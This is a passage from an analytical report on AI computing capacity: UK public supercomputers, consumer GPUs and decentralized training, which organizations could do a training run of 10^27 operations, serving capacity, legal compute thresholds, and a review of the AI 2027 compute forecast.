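*$100K or 100 Days*, a 2024 paper by Khandelwal and colleagues, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that only about one in ten had access to H100s. The paper also measured training speeds on small numbers of chips and calculated that training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, would take 18 days on four GPUs. That is about 1,700 GPU hours, so a single Gateway award would now cover more than five such runs.

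British academics have more options than they did then. A government-commissioned evaluation counted 414 projects at 43 universities on Isambard-AI and Dawn, according to Salmon. Olson reports that in a May 2026 survey, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without it. But a survey of users leaves out everyone who was turned down or never applied.

In a second evaluation, the consultancy Technopolis estimates that national programs meet about 15% of British demand for advanced compute. This figure probably describes how the people in its survey get their compute, and Technopolis warns that the survey is likely to overrepresent users of national facilities. The figure cannot be a share of computing hours, because Technopolis puts demand at 33–40 billion H100 hours a year. 15% of that would be at least 5 billion hours, about 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply.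 By hours, Isambard-AI could meet about 0.1% of the estimated demand.

Nearly half of the users in that survey relied on local or private clusters. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* reports anecdotally that AI researchers often prefer to buy their own hardware, even when it is slower than a shared machine and sits idle much of the time. One suggested reason is that vendors assume in their training materials that the user has full control of the computer. Isambard-AI's designers tried to avoid this problem by supporting the notebooks and software containers people already use in the cloud, which may help explain why the machine is full.

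### Should governments buy more?

The main argument for expanding public compute is that outsiders need it to study and check what companies build. Academic institutions produced about 65% of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 and 10% in 2023, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. They argue that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics, who then work with smaller and weaker models.

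One alternative to a public machine is to give researchers cloud credits, which would cost about the same. Isambard-AI's £300 million, spread over five years at 90% use, comes to about £1.40 or $1.90 per H100 hour. Three-year rental contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per hour in August 2025, and rental prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026. Credits would let researchers move to newer chips as they appear, while Isambard-AI will still have H100s in 2030. A public machine protects its users from price rises and lets the government decide which work comes first.

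Access to existing models would be enough for many researchers. Salmon reports that mentions of AI in research grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years, and few scholars in those fields are likely to need to train a large model. Paying for access to a company's model, or running an open-weight one on a few chips, would probably help them more than a bigger supercomputer would.

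But researchers can't answer some questions through a company's interface. The government's AI Security Institute used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data, so testing it properly requires control over the training. Researchers can also lose access to a company's models. Olson reports that in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

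Better data would help too, but researchers often need compute to use it. Scientists at Imperial College London are using Isambard-AI and National Health Service data to train a model that might detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood test. A health service may be unwilling to send such records to a commercial cloud, and the data would be little use for this purpose without somewhere to train the model.

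More public compute is therefore easiest to justify for research that needs control over training or involves sensitive data, and much harder to justify as a way to match the companies. Even 110,000 H100e would be only about 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the center that operates Isambard-AI, is content with a more modest aim. Olson quotes him as saying, "You can still build something that's good enough."

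## Gaming cards and phones as part of world computing capacity

The counts in the previous sections cover chips made for data centers. Gaming cards, phones and personal computers can do the same kind of arithmetic, and people own billions of them. They may account for a quarter to more than half of the world's theoretical capacity for AI arithmetic, but developers can use very little of it to train large models.

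### The world's computers in 2007

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates the world's total computing capacity from 1986 to 2007. For each type of device, it estimates how many existed and how many instructions per second each could carry out. Like a count in H100e, this measures what the hardware could do, whether or not anyone was using it. A follow-up, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012), lists more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them on computing.

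World computing capacity rose from 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second in 1986 to 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> in 2007, or about 80% a year. The capacity of general-purpose computers, which included PCs, phones, game consoles, servers and supercomputers, grew 61% a year (58% in the first version). The capacity of specialized chips grew 86% a year and made up 97% of the total by 2007.

Graphics processors had provided most of the world's computing capacity since the 1990s. They were mainly in personal computers, so most of that capacity was already in people's homes and offices. Consoles accounted for less than 3% of the total because Hilbert and López classified them as general-purpose computers.

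If one instruction counts as one 8-bit operation, about 100,000 H100s, the number Colossus 1 opened with, could match the world's entire computing capacity in 2007. The comparison is loose because one instruction can do more work than one 8-bit multiplication.

### Counting gaming cards

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research publishes quarterly shipments of graphics cards for desktop PCs. Shipments rose from 8.1 million in the third quarter of 2024 (I-Connect007, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24*, 2024) to 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Jon Peddie Research, *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). They have averaged about 10 million a quarter since the start of 2024. At that rate, about 120 million cards are in use if a card lasts three years, and about 200 million if it lasts five.

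The firm's own forecasts of the number of cards in use cover almost the same range. They went from 119 million by 2028 to 152 million by 2029 (Peddie, 2025, *Global add-in board market*), and then to 193 million by 2030.

Nvidia advertises its newest gaming cards with sparse 4-bit ratings. The top model, the RTX 5090, is rated at 3,352 trillion operations per second. Halving that for dense arithmetic and again for 8-bit numbers gives 838 trillion, or 0.42 H100e. By the same method, the much cheaper RTX 5060 comes to 154 trillion, or 0.08 H100e.

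The low case below assumes that the average card is about as fast as an RTX 4060, a mainstream card from 2023. The high case assumes an RTX 5070, which is about twice as fast.

The rows for phones and PCs are much rougher because the numbers of devices and the average phone speeds are assumptions. Microsoft requires "Copilot+" PCs to have an AI processor that can perform at least 40 trillion operations per second. The best phones reach about 35 trillion, while many cheap ones have no useful AI processor.

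| Hardware | Low case | H100e | High case | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 120 million × 120 trillion | 7 million | 200 million × 250 trillion | 25 million |
| Phones | 1 billion × 5 trillion | 2.5 million | 2 billion × 20 trillion | 20 million |
| PCs with AI processors | 100 million × 40 trillion | 2 million | 200 million × 50 trillion | 5 million |
| All three | | 12 million | | 50 million |

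The industry had sold about 33 million H100e of data-center chips by the end of June 2026. Gaming cards alone would therefore make up 18% of the combined capacity in the low case and 43% in the high case. Adding phones and PCs raises these shares to 26% and 60%. The high case is probably too high because it assumes both a long service life and a fast average card, even though five-year-old cards are slow. But both cases leave out consoles and the graphics chips in gaming laptops.

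The estimate depends more on the assumed mix of models than on the number of cards. A stock of 160 million cards would total 12 million H100e if all were RTX 5060s and 68 million, twice the data-center total, if all were RTX 5090s. Replacing a tenth of the RTX 5060s with RTX 5090s would add more than 5 million H100e.

The consumer share is falling. The cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 added 0.8 to 1.6 million H100e, while data-center chips added about 7 million. Peddie expects card shipments to shrink by 2.5% a year through 2030.

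### Why little of this capacity is usable

Memory is the first obstacle. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, less than half as much as an H100, so storing DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800 gigabytes of parameters would take 25 cards. Training a model takes several times more memory than storing it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that most methods for training on scattered computers also require each participant to hold the entire model.

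Home internet connections are an even bigger problem. In ordinary training, the participants exchange their proposed changes to every parameter after each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works this out for a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek V3, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each change takes 32 bits, and the participant has to send one set and receive another:

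671 billion × 32 bits × 2 ÷ 60 million bits per second = about 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

DeepSeek V3 needed about 235,000 such updates, which would take more than 5,000 years.

Developers can cut the 5,000 years to about 16 months by letting each participant train alone for 500 steps between exchanges and rounding each change to 4 bits. This makes the model somewhat worse, and the loss in quality grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to get the same result.

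Owners also want to use their devices. A card that is available for eight hours a day provides at best a third of its rated capacity, and the owner pays for the electricity. Phones have small batteries and overheat quickly.

Pooling gaming cards and phones would require persuading millions of owners to take part and checking that they do the work honestly. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, gives an idea of how many might join. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, more than all the computers on the TOP500 list at the time. An older gaming card, the RTX 3090, can do about 36 trillion 32-bit operations per second, according to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. About 68,000 of these cards, or less than 0.1% of the gaming cards in use today, could match Folding@home's peak. Payment might attract more owners. Bitcoin's network, which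 pays participants, has grown to about $30 billion of equipment, enough money for a gigawatt-scale AI data center.

### Training runs spread over the internet

Several groups have trained language models on computers connected only by the internet. The operations in this table are six per parameter for each token of training text:

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
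| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approved participants |
| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 contributed computers, plus the organizer's own |
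| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 48 A100s in five data centers |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Home and cloud GPUs |

Covenant-72B is the largest decentralized training run by total computation. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 67% on a standard test of general knowledge, compared with 66% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. But the run's participants used data-center chips rather than gaming cards, and renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour. The 17 or so participants had at least 340 H100e in total, and Colossus 2 has more than 3,000 times as much.

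The run's communication figures also seem to require a much faster connection than a home one. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging changes took only 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training, with limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They compressed the changes more than 146-fold, to about 16 gigabits per participant. Even so, downloading the changes from 19 others at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds fits if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, giving a total download speed of 4 gigabits per second.

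Pluralis, a company that organizes open training runs, avoids the memory problem by splitting the model across computers. In Pluralis-8B, each computer held one of seven groups of layers and passed its intermediate results to a computer holding the next group. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Agora* that these results would normally take up 671 megabits for each piece of text, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. They designed the model so that the results could be compressed about 100-fold without losing information.

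The system handled 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days, or one change about every 45 minutes. It did 63% as much training per unit of rated compute as a server of H100s would. However, contributors needed a connection of 200 megabits per second, more than three times the typical home upload speed.

Avraham and colleagues describe the contributed computers as mostly consumer GPUs, but these did only a small part of the work. Pluralis's undated snapshot of the run's dashboard shows the company's own machines providing 92% of the computing capacity and contributors providing 8%. The total was about 28,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, equal to about 29 H100s, so the contributors' share was equal to two or three H100s. Node0, the company's earlier run, relied more on volunteers but processed less than a tenth as much text.

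Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a training run that also split the model among single GPUs and reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data center. The organizers stopped the run after only two days to save money, so it tested the system but did not produce a useful model. All the GPUs were in professional data centers, with a median upload speed of 856 megabits per second.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It estimated that compute was growing about 20-fold a year for internet runs and fivefold for frontier runs, which would close the gap in five and a half years if both trends held. The runs in the table have grown more slowly than that. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, so the gap to the newest frontier models has probably widened.

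Internet training still matters for AI regulation, because rules that rely on monitoring large data centers would miss a model trained on scattered computers. For now, this applies to models up to the size of Covenant-72B, and that limit will rise as internet training runs grow.

### Running models at home

Consumer hardware is much better at running models than at training them. A model that fits on one card needs no connection to other computers, and how fast it answers a single user depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The RTX 5090 launched at about $2,000, and Nvidia rates its memory at about 1.8 terabytes per second, more than half the H100's speed.

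In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090 could run open-weight models as capable as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to score well on benchmarks. Cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, such as the RTX 3090 and 4090, can run a 30-billion-parameter model, according to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Supports Running Persistent OpenClaw Agents on RTX Consumer GPUs?* (2026).

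The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than that. Since January 2026, they have been about four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, but that figure covers models of any size. Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of today's largest open-weight models, in late 2027. That model would have to be smaller and more efficient than GLM 5.2, which does not fit on the card.

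Home computers that can run models could also help with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts often takes more than 90% of the time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*. The company had Macs with no direct links between them produce the attempts, while a data-center GPU updated the model. Each Mac has to hold the whole model in memory, so this works only for models that fit on one computer.

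## A training run of 10^27 operations: how many organizations could do it

A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations is about 2,000 times the size of Covenant-72B, the largest training run done over the internet, and about 50 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4. How many organizations have enough data-center chips for it depends on how long the run may take, whether rented chips count, and how much of its compute each one can spare.

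### From operations to days

The length of a run follows from a simple formula:

days = operations ÷ (chips × peak rate × utilization × 86,400)

At 8 bits and 30% utilization, an H100 does about 5.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so 10<sup>27</sup> operations take 19.5 million chip-days, or 195,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) running for 100 days. Renting them would cost about $700 million at $1.50 per H100e-hour, or $2.1 billion at the roughly $4.50 that Google pays SpaceX.

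Other assumptions change the answer by up to a factor of ten:

| Number format | Utilization | Duration | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 30% | 270 days | 72,000 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 100 days | 146,000 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 100 days | 195,000 |
| 16-bit | 30% | 100 days | 390,000 |
| 16-bit | 30% | 50 days | 780,000 |

A run of 270 days is close to a practical limit. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months rarely make economic sense, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish sooner.

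### The largest runs so far

The largest run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers rarely publish such figures now, so larger runs have probably taken place. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations and thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have used as many.

In a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, Nesov calculates that a 300-megawatt cluster, which holds about 200,000 H100s, can do 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in three months at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization. Anthropic could have done a run of this size with a plausible share of its chips, but the calculation is weak evidence that it did, because the 300 megawatts and the three months are assumptions. Still, 10<sup>27</sup> is probably within the range of the largest runs of 2026.

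### Who has enough chips

The table applies three rules, all with a bar of 195,000 H100e:

| Rule | Organizations that pass | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Owned that much at the end of 2025 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave, xAI | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |
| Had that much for its own AI models at the end of 2025, owned or rented | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance |
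| Used a single site that large by the end of May 2026 | The same five developers | Microsoft, the unnamed tenant of a site in Malaysia |

Nine organizations pass the first or second rule, counting Google and DeepMind as one. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out their chips, so they would have to take them back from customers. Microsoft and Amazon own far more compute than the run needs, but Epoch AI does not know how much of that compute their own model developers get. The other five organizations clearly pass, and Microsoft and Amazon probably could do the run if their managers made it a priority.

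Requiring the run to fit at a single site excludes none of the five organizations. In Epoch AI's list of data centers, eight sites had reached 195,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and 13 had by the end of May 2026. The list is incomplete, so there may be more. Training at 16-bit precision doubles the requirement to 390,000 H100e, which only five of the 13 sites meet, none of them Google's.

Google could combine enough compute for the run by linking sites. It has data centers in Omaha and, within about an hour's drive, in Papillion, Lincoln and Council Bluffs. None had 195,000 H100e in May 2026, but together they had about 440,000. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training over several locations more often as it gets harder to find enough power in one place. But linking sites takes work, and SpaceX struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

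Chinese companies are the hardest to assess. At the end of 2025 they held just over 1 million H100e of legally bought chips. If five companies held equal shares, each would be almost exactly at the threshold. ByteDance is the most likely to meet it because it also rents a large cluster in Malaysia. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 130,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, so it would need 150 days to complete the run. Huawei's site at Horinger would need about 240 days. Both estimates assume that the chips there can train in 8 bits and reach 30% utilization, which is optimistic given the state of Chinese chip software.

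No public machine in operation is nearly fast enough for a run of this size. El Capitan would take more than a year and Isambard-AI almost ten years. The planned American machine Solstice would be fast enough if its 100,000 Blackwells are whole chips.

A newcomer with a billion dollars could also try to rent chips. Google's contract with SpaceX alone covers about 280,000 H100e, if the chips are Blackwells. But it would be hard to find an owner with that many chips free.

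### How much of its compute a developer can spare

The count above assumes that a developer can use its chips as it likes, but most of those chips are already in use. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days would have taken half of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2024. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that tying up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible," because OpenAI needs those chips to serve users and run experiments.

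Fleets have grown so fast that a training run of 10^27 operations now takes a much smaller share of an organization's compute. At the end of 2025, it would have taken 11% of OpenAI's compute, 12% of DeepMind's, 16% of Anthropic's, 20% of Meta's and 32% of xAI's.

Even these shares can be too large, since only about half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025 and experiments usually take most of that half. Suppose each developer uses half its compute for research and can give a third of that half, or a sixth of its total, to one final run. OpenAI would have had 290,000 H100e for the run, DeepMind 264,000 and Anthropic 198,000. Meta, with 166,000, and xAI, with 103,000, would have had too little, so the number of developers able to do the run falls from five to three.

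A developer can choose to commit more than a sixth of its compute to a run. xAI had the smallest of the five fleets at the end of 2025, yet it did the largest run that Epoch AI has estimated. But its owner, SpaceX, now sells about $26 billion of GPU time a year to Anthropic and Google, according to SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta Superintelligence*.

Forecasts of capacity can also overstate what is available for training. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to reach five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, including the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models. Nesov leaves those chips out because Anthropic can't train on them, and expects about 3 gigawatts. At Anthropic's 2025 average of 865 H100e per megawatt, 3 gigawatts is about 2.6 million H100e, and a 10<sup>27</sup> run would take about 7% of them.

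### A rising bar and cheaper capabilities

| Operations | H100e for 100 days | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,950 | About a third of Isambard-AI |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 19,500 | A little less than Germany's JUPITER |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 195,000 | 13 known sites in May 2026 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.95 million | More than any developer used at the end of 2025 |
| 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 43 million | About the world stock in September 2026 |

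The last row is Nesov's projection for the largest run of 2031. For 2028, Nesov projects 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, which would need 3.9 million H100e. At the end of 2025, only Google owned that many.

More organizations can do a training run of a fixed size each year, but if the threshold rises with the frontier, the number that can meet it may hardly change, or may fall. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while sales of AI compute have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. A developer can keep up for a while by using more of its fleet or training for longer, but if its fleet grows only as fast as the industry's total compute, it will eventually be unable to do a frontier run.

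For many purposes, the number of organizations that can build a model as capable as today's best matters more than the number that can do a 10<sup>27</sup> run. It also grows faster, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a high estimate of that reduction. At that rate, a developer could match the capability of a model from a 10<sup>27</sup> run a year later with about 3,300 H100e for 100 days, which is less than Isambard-AI has.

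A commenter there objects that the detailed results show the method is unreliable, and the only defense offered is that nobody can be confident in the particular number. But even a threefold improvement each year would cut the requirement to about 22,000 H100e after two years, which is below JUPITER's 24,000.

### Who could serve a frontier model

Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes a different amount of compute from training it, and the chips must stay available for as long as people use the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's chips could produce. It assumes that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's compute, all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The calculation includes the time the chips spend on arithmetic and on reading memory,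 and Epoch AI adjusted it to fit 111 tests on real machines.

The result depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it answers. The last column below is a rough calculation of the compute needed to serve 500 million people who each make 20 requests a day:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | H100e for 500 million people |
|---|---|---|
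| 8,000 (ordinary chat) | 20 billion | 50,000 |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 170,000 |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | 2 million |

These are averages, and a company also needs spare chips for busy hours. The best closed models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Even so, every organization that could do the training run could also offer an ordinary chatbot on this scale. Long agent sessions for the same number of people would have needed more compute than any of the five developers had at the end of 2025.

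A developer can avoid this requirement by publishing its model's weights, as DeepSeek does, and letting other companies run the model.

Epoch AI argues that demand for model output is outgrowing supply. It estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has the total for all companies, according to an outside estimate. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Most of that range exceeds what the chips in the table could supply at the longest context.

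Signs of a compute shortage appeared in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run down faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant surged. GPU rental prices also rose.

The tenfold growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures tokens that companies did supply, probably by using smaller models, more efficient software and previously idle chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know which models produced the tokens. Li later found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which narrows the gap but is still well below tenfold. A shortage of capacity for the largest models on long tasks seems likely, but everyday users could move to smaller models that are nearly as good.

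### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use the number of training operations to decide which models need more oversight. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which include models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> for its controls, but the Trump administration announced that May that it was withdrawing the framework. California passed a law later that year that also uses 10<sup>26</sup>.

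Isambard-AI could cross the EU's threshold in 36 days if it did nothing else, so such a threshold takes in more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 40% of it would train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that, and divided it among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets:

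| Released by the end of | Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Above 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement provides little additional evidence.

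In the first months, model counts roughly matched Kumar and Manning's forecast. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about halfway between their figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Epoch had estimates above 10<sup>26</sup> for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and called the Claude estimate speculative. Nesov's one or two models at 10<sup>27</sup> fit the median forecast of two for the end of 2026.

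The forecast of 24 models above 10<sup>26</sup> is much harder to check, because outsiders often have to infer a model's training compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Nesov starts from the chips OpenAI probably had and estimates about 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above the American threshold.

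### Oversight when few companies can train at the frontier

A high threshold is practical to enforce because compute is concentrated. At 10<sup>27</sup>, a regulator would deal with perhaps five to ten developers, and most of their chips are in large data centers that are hard to hide. If a developer rents chips, the regulator could check its reports against the cloud company's records. At 10<sup>25</sup>, the regulator would have to keep track of anyone with 2,000 H100s. Kumar and Manning support using compute as a first filter because it is easy to measure and related to a model's capabilities, but they warn that regulators may not have enough staff to handle the growing number of models.

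One remedy is to tie the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, with little change through 2028, so the regulator's workload would be stable. But if a model of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is dangerous, it does not become safer because someone else trains a larger one. A moving threshold makes sense mainly if the worry is new capabilities that nobody has studied.

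A fixed threshold on training compute becomes less protective as developers learn to do more with less compute. The regulator may have to lower it to cover the same risks, even though the number of models is a reason to raise it. Distillation makes this worse, because a small training run can copy part of what a large one achieved. Reasoning models also get some of their ability from the compute they use while answering, which the threshold doesn't cover.

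Enforcement also depends on what companies disclose. A regulator would need records from the developer or the data center's owner to tell whether a site's chips are being used for one large training run, for hundreds of experiments or for running a chatbot.

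## The AI 2027 forecast and other projections to 2030

How many developers can do a training run of a given size in 2028 or 2030 depends on how much compute exists by then. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the most detailed public projections, came out in April 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about three years. It estimates that the world had 10 million H100e in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027, which is growth of about 2.25 times a year. The estimate depends very little on the rest of the scenario, so readers can judge it separately.

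### How the forecast works

Dean multiplied the area of AI chips that factories would make each year by the average computing power per unit of area:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area produced, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Computing power per area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e added | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
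| World stock at year end, H100e | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The stock in the last row does not exactly equal the running total of additions.

Dean projected that computing power per unit of chip area would keep growing at the historical rate Epoch AI had estimated, a factor of 1.35 a year. Nvidia's plans seemed to fit this trend. Dean expected the Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times the area, which implies 2.5 times the computing power per unit of area over three years, or a factor of about 1.35 a year.

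Dean based the growth in area on the inputs whose supply would grow most slowly, which were packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wafers were less of a constraint. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and would need no more than about 40% in 2027 even if output doubled every year. Suppliers planned to expand both packaging and HBM capacity by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double capacity every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and use taller stacks of memory. The area therefore grows by a factor of about 1.65 a year, and multiplying this by 1.35 gives about 2.2.

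Using AI to design chips is an important part of the wider scenario, but it hardly affects these numbers. It raises the 2027 figure for computing power per area from 2.2 to 2.4, which adds about 5 million H100e.

### How accurate it has been

AI 2027 projected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold and 16 million were operating, so the forecast was close by either measure.

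The forecast was less accurate about growth. It had the stock growing 2.1 times in 2025, from 8.5 million to 18 million, but by Epoch AI's count the stock tripled that year, so it must have started at less than 7 million. Dean's starting point was too high and the growth too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

By September 2026 the industry had sold about 40 million H100e, the total that AI 2027 forecast for the end of the year. If quarterly sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate given in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, cumulative sales will reach a little over 50 million by the end of 2026 and about 135 million by the end of 2027. If chips take one quarter to install, about 40 million will be running at the end of 2026 and just under 110 million a year later. On these assumptions, the forecast is too low for chips sold and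 almost exactly right for chips in operation.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, also rates compute growth as "mostly on pace". But it finds that progress across all the scenario's quantitative predictions has been only about 65% as fast as predicted.

The division among companies was less accurate. The second column below adds the compute that Dean expected each company to gain in 2025 to its holdings at the end of 2024:

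| Owner | Forecast for end of 2025, H100e | Later estimate | Forecast share of world, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million | about 5 million | 18% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 3.3 million | 18% |
| Amazon | 3.6 million | 2.2 million | 18% |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 9% |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.55 million | 9% |

The forecast for xAI was almost three times too high. Dean had relied on an announcement that the company would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025.

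The forecast for users was more accurate. It put the leading developer's share at 9% of 18 million H100e around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million. Dean expected the leading developer's share to reach about 20% by the end of 2027.

The AI 2027 forecast overestimated the largest training run, however. Dean expected a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to finish by February 2026, about three times Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5. One likely reason is that Dean assumed 40% of a leading developer's compute went to training runs and only 4–5% to experiments, whereas Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

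The forecast also underestimated electricity use. Dean expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, but they had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Dean allowed 1,000 watts of facility power per H100, while Epoch AI's rule of thumb is 1,400 watts.

### Why 2030 is much harder to forecast

Small differences in growth rates compound. Growth of 3.3 times a year gives only about 1.5 times as much compute after one year as growth of 2.25, but almost seven times as much after five. Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025:

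| Growth per year | Stock at end of 2030, H100e | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 150 million | 40–85 GW |
| 2.25× | 1.15 billion | 320–640 GW |
| 3.3× | 7.8 billion | 2,200–4,300 GW |

The power column starts from 30 gigawatts for 20 million H100e, or 1,500 watts each. The lower figure assumes that compute per watt improves by 40% a year, as it has recently. The higher one assumes 22%, the rate in Dean's table.

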